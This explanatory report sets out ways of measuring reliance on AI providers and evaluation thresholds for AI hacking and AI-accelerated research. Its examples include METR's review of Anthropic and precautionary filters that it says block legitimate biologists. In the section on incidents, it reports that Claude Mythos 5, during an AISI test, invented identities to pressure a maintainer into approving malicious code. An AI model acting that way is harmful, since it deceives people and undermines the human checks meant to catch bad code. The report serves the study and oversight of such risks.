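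Britain has some of the best public data. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named. The top three model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers named, up from 18% in 2022. However, firms rated only about 16% of their third-party AI uses as highly material, so they did not necessarily depend heavily on the providers they used most.

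The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the latest survey in the series. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 (ifeng), gives some of its results. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three suppliers accounted for 79% of cloud and computing relationships. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. About 100 firms completed the survey, so the rise in the three suppliers' share from 73% to 79% could easily reflect a different sample or a slightly different question.

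British regulators can also directly oversee suppliers designated as "critical third parties". Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle became the first four in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). The regulators' reason was that a failure at one of them could affect financial stability and services that millions of people use (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). By November, the total was nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

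In April, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that financial firms had not yet adopted AI in ways that created systemic risk, but it asked for more work on agents, according to The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning*. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe a workshop where members found few alternatives to the main providers of models and computing power.

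### Which finance measures carry over

The Basel importance score carries over well to AI because it uses quantities that regulators can count and needs no market prices, though they would have to replace loans and derivatives with measures of dependence on AI.

Stress tests also carry over from banking, but they would count the hospitals still treating patients instead of measuring a bank's remaining capital. Suppose regulators test what would happen if an AI provider went offline for three days. Of the 150 hospitals that use it for admissions, 90 have a working fallback and 60 would turn patients away. If only 35 would turn patients away in the same test a year later, the hospitals have become more resilient, even if the provider has replaced its model.

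Regulators should also test scenarios in which a model stays online but gives wrong answers, since hospitals won't switch to a fallback until somebody notices. Cecchetti and colleagues note that traditional stress tests poorly capture a flaw in a shared model because they track what banks owe one another. UK Finance, a trade body for banks, says the Bank of England is considering AI scenarios for its cyber and operational tests, with an emphasis on disruption at many firms at once.

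ΔCoVaR can't be applied to AI in its original form, which relies on share prices. Public hospitals have no share price, and an AI company's share price reflects its expected profits much more than the damage an outage would do to its customers. But regulators could make the same comparison using outage records. If hospitals lose 1% of appointments on an ordinary day and 21% when an AI provider is down, the difference is 20 percentage points. As in finance, this wouldn't prove that the provider caused the losses, since a cloud failure might have disrupted both the hospitals and the provider. Long outages are also rare, so the estimate would be based on very few days.

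SRISK, which estimates a capital shortfall, is the least applicable to AI. An AI provider with plenty of capital can still send out a bad update, and raising more money wouldn't restore the service that day. The nearest equivalent is a shortage of computing capacity. If a failed provider normally handles 30 million hospital requests a day, and rivals and local systems can take on 18 million, the shortfall is 12 million requests a day.

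### A score for one provider

The table applies the Basel method to an invented company, Provider A, using made-up figures for one country's hospitals. A score of 3,000 means a 30% share.

| Category | Indicator | Provider A | All providers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Hospital requests per day | 30 million | 100 million | 3,000 |
| Criticality | Services that would stop within a day of losing the provider | 240 | 600 | 4,000 |
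| Interconnectedness | Hospital software products built on the provider's models | 90 | 200 | 4,500 |
| Substitutability | Hospitals that would need over a week to switch | 150 | 250 | 6,000 |
| Reach | Emergency departments that rely on the provider | 36 | 120 | 3,000 |
| Average | | | | 4,100 |

Provider A handles 30% of requests, but its overall score equals a 41% share, mainly because its customers find it hard to leave. If 100 of the 150 hospitals that are slow to switch prepared a fallback, Provider A's substitutability score would fall to 3,333 and its average to about 3,570.

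Like the Basel score, this score wouldn't rise if hospitals' dependence on every provider grew at the same rate, so regulators should publish the counts next to the scores. They should also score cloud companies separately, since Provider A and its main rival may use the same cloud company.

Providers would have some reason to understate these figures, but regulators could also collect them from hospitals and compare the two. Such checks are harder for open-weight models, which anyone can download without signing a contract.

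### Across model generations

These measures may outlast several generations of models because most don't depend on what a model can do. If Provider A released a model twice as good at diagnosis, none of the provider's figures would change until hospitals changed how they used its models. A switching time of one week means the same in 2026 as in 2030, and better models can't max out a count of emergency departments as they can a test score.

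The other two measures need more upkeep. To compare models' errors, evaluators need questions that the models still get wrong. Two models that each score 98% on a 500-question test make only ten mistakes, too few for a reliable comparison. For experiments on agents, evaluators need new faults as old ones become familiar, and they have to repeat the experiments whenever a provider changes the model behind its agents.

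None of these measures would reveal a dangerous model with few users. Suppose a company has a model that can design new pathogens and gives it to three vetted laboratories but no hospitals. The model would score zero on every line of the table, and the laboratories could switch to another model the same day. If someone stole a copy, the number of users would rise by only one. Regulators therefore can't treat a low importance score as a reason to skip capability tests.

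## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

Tests, scales and harm estimates all have to lead to a yes-or-no decision about whether extra safeguards apply to a model. Anterola and colleagues propose two rules for making that decision. For hacking, it would depend on whether a model can complete an attack in a test. For AI research, where nobody can yet list the routes to harm, it would depend on how fast a company's models are improving.

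### A single complete attack

The hacking rule requires extra safeguards for any model that completes all 32 steps of the attack on the simulated corporate network, even once, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Evaluators have to fix the harness and the number of attempts beforehand. Anterola and colleagues prefer "any success" to a minimum success rate such as 5% because no model from before 2026 had completed the attack, and because a company can always argue that the minimum should have been higher, such as 8%.

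Under the proposed shared rule, two models from April 2026 would both have triggered safeguards. GPT-5.5 completed two of ten attacks, and OpenAI classified it as High for cybersecurity, added safeguards and launched a trusted-access programme. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced 16 days earlier, completed six of ten and had also found a previously unknown flaw in the FreeBSD operating system without human help. But Anthropic's policy required no response, because it contains no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still restrict the model voluntarily, though outsiders had no written commitment to hold it to.

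Mythos Preview was probably better at hacking, but ten attempts per model are too few to establish that, because two equally good models would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in six.

Anterola and colleagues also wanted to stop the decision from depending on one lucky run, so they require the lower end of the model's exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval to be above zero. This adds no protection, because the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once. One success in ten attempts gives a 95% interval of 0.25% to 45%, and even one success in 1,000 gives a lower end above zero.

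One genuine success proves that a model can complete the attack, but evaluators are more likely to see one the more times they try. The number of attempts is therefore an unstated part of the threshold.

| True success rate | Any success in 10 attempts | Any success in 59 attempts | At least two successes in 59 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 12% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | 80% |
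| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, a company that makes ten attempts will more often than not see no successes. Requiring two successes would protect against a fluke, such as a scoring fault, but evaluators would then need many more attempts to detect such a model.

Ten failures are therefore weak evidence of safety. On the same kind of two-sided interval, zero successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate of up to 31%. To rule out a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, evaluators need 59 straight failures, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. (That is a one-sided limit, which would put the figure for ten failures at 26%.)

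A 5% success rate is worth ruling out because attackers can try again. At the Fable 5.2 prices given earlier, an attempt using 100 million tokens costs between $800 and $4,000, so the ransomware gang with $100,000 could afford at least 25 attempts. If the attempts were independent and the target didn't notice the failures, 25 attempts would give the gang a 72% chance of at least one success. Running the 59 attempts would cost a company about $47,000 to $236,000, very little compared with the cost of developing a frontier model.

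A better rule would require safeguards unless the company had shown that the success rate was below 5%. Running too few attempts would then leave the safeguards in place, whereas under the proposed rule it makes a crossing less likely to be found.

The fixed token budget makes results comparable, but it has to rise as attackers' budgets grow.

Anterola and colleagues intend this rule to be the lowest of several thresholds. Higher thresholds would cover models that find unknown flaws on their own and models that break into well-defended targets. Anterola and colleagues think AI systems have already reached the flaw-finding level for open-source software, citing TitanCA, a group of AI agents that found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws. The paper names a test for that level but no passing score. Models as capable as GPT-6 Astra probably cross the lowest threshold routinely, so the missing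 numbers for the higher thresholds matter more.

### How companies define dangerous speed

AI that speeds up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner and leave defenders less time to prepare. The three largest developers all have a threshold for this, but they word it differently.

| Rule | Speed | Compared with | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Twice as fast | The fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | One year, going by an explanation in the April version |
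| OpenAI | A new model generation in a fifth of the time | 2024 | "Several months" |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | Not stated |
| Proposed common rule | Five times as fast | A fixed past trend | At least three months |

According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's July wording also requires that AI plausibly explains the speed-up. OpenAI's example is progress from its o1 model to o3 in only four weeks.

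Anterola and colleagues argue that the two numerical rules are more similar than they look. A year at twice the normal speed produces 24 months of progress, and three months at five times the normal speed produces 15. Both are 12 months more than the trend would produce in the same time. The rules match only if "several months" means three and both companies use the same baseline. If "several months" means six, OpenAI's rule requires 24 extra months of progress.

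The proposed rule uses the higher speed, five times the trend, because every company has in effect already accepted it. Both rules require the same amount of extra progress, but they aren't equally protective. A company that ran at three times the trend for a year would gain 24 extra months of progress, twice what either rule requires, and could continue indefinitely without triggering the proposed rule. A rule based on the extra progress accumulated over a year would catch both a short burst and a long, slower acceleration.

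### Working out the ratio for Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues applied their rule to Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of the capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Anthropic selects its own benchmarks, so its index scores don't match Epoch AI's. The calculation has three steps.

1. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 after 134 days. The gain of 16 points corresponds to 43.6 points a year.
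2. Claude 3 Opus had scored 122, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 138 after 357 days. That gives a baseline of 16.4 points a year.
3. Dividing 43.6 by 16.4 gives 2.66, well below five.

The calculation leaves out Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 152, because it came only 61 days before Mythos Preview and the rule requires a window of at least three months. The scores were read off a chart, and if each could be off by one point, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.4.

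The choice of baseline matters even more. By the same scores, Anthropic's index rose by only 9.4 points a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. The table shows the ratio for Mythos Preview under different choices.

| Window | Baseline: Claude 3 Opus to 3.7 Sonnet (16.4 a year) | Baseline: Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.5 (13.3 a year) | Baseline: 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 (9.4 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
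| Since Opus 4.6 (61 days) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Since Opus 4.5 (134 days) | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.7 |

A slow period just before a jump makes the jump look larger. A longer window makes it look smaller, because the recent average then includes the slow period. Over the 13 months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, progress was 20.6 points a year, only 1.3 times the original baseline. A company could therefore use nearly the same data to report either that progress had hardly accelerated or that it was close to five times the normal rate.

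The release date also affects the result. If Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back for 60 more days, its rate would have fallen to 30.1 points a year and the ratio to 1.8. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model becomes available inside the company, but outsiders often don't know that date.

They also insist on a fixed baseline period. For example, a company's index might rise by ten points in the first year, then rise half again as fast each year as it did the year before.

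| Year | Points gained | Compared with the previous year | Compared with year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | | |
| 2 | 15.0 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 22.5 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 4 | 33.8 | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 5 | 50.6 | 1.5 times | 5.1 times |

If the company updates the baseline every year, it will never report even a doubling. If it keeps the baseline fixed, it will exceed Anthropic's level in year 3 and the proposed common rule's level in year 5.

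A high ratio doesn't show that AI caused the speed-up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos jump, suggests that Anthropic may have used more training compute than its usual trend would predict, in which case later models might return to a slower pace. Anterola and colleagues think the cause matters less than it seems, because faster progress leaves defenders less time whatever the reason. Their rule also reacts late, because Mythos Preview could not have contributed to its own improvement over Opus 4.5, and any research help it gives will appear only in later models.

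### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Applying Anthropic's rule properly requires data that only Anthropic has. METR had access to much of it from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free tokens. METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

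METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4.

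*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including newer, unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, but the internal models make that harder to believe.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but considered this very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave the polls little weight. A researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

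Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold is unclear. The company said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

Whether the threshold has been crossed may depend on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's rule refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In the scores that Anterola and colleagues used, progress up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 23% faster than over the whole period to Opus 4.5. If METR's data follow the same pattern, 1.9 times the average is only about 1.5 times the fastest rate, and Anthropic is still some way from the threshold. Cotra could still be right, because METR also relied on evidence that isn't public.

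According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and the key evidence it removed includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would worsen the danger METR was measuring. But the redactions leave readers unable to tell whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

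Anthropic's public report showed that careful wording can hide how close a company is to a threshold. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic did publicly lower its confidence in its judgement that the factor was below two, because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated.

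METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. When an estimate is this close to a threshold, companies should publish the estimate and its range, not just whether the threshold was crossed.

In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) also found poor evidence behind a conclusion it accepted. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. The report had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

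### False alarms and missed crossings

A company can mistakenly apply safeguards to a harmless model or fail to apply them to a dangerous one. With the same evidence, any rule that makes one mistake rarer makes the other more common. If unnecessary safeguards would cost $50 million in lost sales and blocked work, and a missed danger would cost $5 billion, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above about 1%.

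Suppose also that evaluators initially think there is a 30% chance that the model can complete the network attack in 5% of attempts, and a 70% chance that it will always fail. After ten straight failures, the chance that it has the 5% success rate is still 20%. After 59, that chance is about 2%, so safeguards would remain worthwhile even though the test would have ruled out a 5% success rate at the usual 95% confidence level. The chance would fall below 1% only after 74 straight failures.

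A company deciding for itself would probably demand stronger evidence of danger, because it bears most of the losses from a false alarm, in lost customers, while a missed attack harms hospitals and their patients.

In biology, where evidence is especially thin, companies have often been cautious. In May 2025, as a precaution, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and it kept later models in the same category. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology, although it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold.

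Precaution makes sense here because a failure to find uplift proves little. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by the research organisation RAND that found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with and without an AI model. But the experiment may have been too small to detect a real effect. Anterola and colleagues would like a rule that sets a fixed limit on uplift, such as a doubling, and compares it with experts' estimates of uplift at the practical stages of making a weapon. Nobody has yet produced those estimates.

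Precautionary labels can become permanent. If every new model goes into the same category, the category no longer shows which models are more dangerous, and the filters keep blocking legitimate biologists. Companies should state in advance what evidence would lead them to remove the label. For example, a company might remove it if a trial with people showed, with 95% confidence, that the model raised novices' chance of success by less than a tenth.

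A company can also respond to doubt by reinterpreting the threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that under a literal reading of its wording on novel weapons, "many models already" gave significant help. It argued that this reading missed the danger the policy was about, and concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 was below the threshold. The next month, it revised the threshold. Anthropic may well be right about the danger, since its old wording was very loose. But this is a rare case in which outsiders can see that models met a threshold's literal wording shortly before the company changed it.

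### Checking the rules against events

Incident reports can show whether a threshold missed something. For example, Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI has found no evidence that this caused real-world harm, but a near miss can still reveal behaviour that the company's tests didn't cover.

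Regulators are beginning to collect such data. Uuk reports that in November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response.

Incident counts need a denominator, such as the number of tasks performed. If agents cause 12 incidents in 2 million tasks one year and 18 in 6 million the next, the rate has halved even though the total has risen by half. Better monitoring also finds more incidents, so a company that monitors more closely can appear more dangerous. Regulators could partly correct for this by planting a known number of harmless faults and recording how many the company's monitors catch.

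*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that could accompany a rule on the speed of progress. They include incidents in which AI systems subvert control, the share of researchers' time spent on different tasks, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and later reviews of how many errors human oversight missed. No single measure is reliable, but some combinations would be alarming. For example, if a company let AI make more of its important decisions while reviewers found more defects in AI-written research, that would be a problem in addition to the speed of progress. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals.

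Back-testing applies a rule to past models to see when it would have triggered safeguards. The hacking rule would have triggered them for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, but for none of the four earlier models in the series. This is weak support for the rule, because Anterola and colleagues chose it after seeing these results. A stronger test would be to leave the rule unchanged from now on and check over the next two years whether criminals carry out more successful attacks with models that trigger it than with models that don't.

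The rule on the speed of progress is harder to back-test because no company is known to have reached five times its past trend. Discoveries outside the companies could provide some evidence. In an analysis METR published in August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked through public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had increased the rate of discovery. A company can't change those counts by choosing different benchmarks, but they can also rise because more people are searching.

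### Auditors and changes to the rules

Outside auditors can check evidence that companies won't publish. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors get more internal information and examine the whole organisation. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception, but the methods for the third and fourth levels don't exist yet.

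Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access, but METR's work there also shows the limits of access that a company grants voluntarily. Partway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

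Brundage and colleagues would require waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and rules to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. They would let auditors give the full report to boards and sometimes regulators, and a redacted one to the public. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report on Anthropic. Either arrangement would let outsiders check the evidence without revealing it to the company's rivals.

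Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse when they no longer hold. A new model or a serious incident would prompt another review. METR published its assessment on November 5, and Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the same month, so even a good audit may need an update within weeks.

A company should not have sole power to change a rule it has to obey. Some of the most important choices don't appear in a threshold's wording. For the hacking rule, these are the number of attempts, the token budget and the harness; for the speed rule, they are the baseline years, the window, the benchmarks in the index and the date that counts as a release. An auditor or regulator should approve these choices before the company knows the new model's results, and approve any later change that would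 make the threshold harder to cross. The company could still tighten its own rule without approval.

No regulator has this power over a common threshold today. Anterola and colleagues point out that California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for failing to meet an industry-wide standard. Once a company has loosened its framework and published a justification, the state can hold it only to the looser version.
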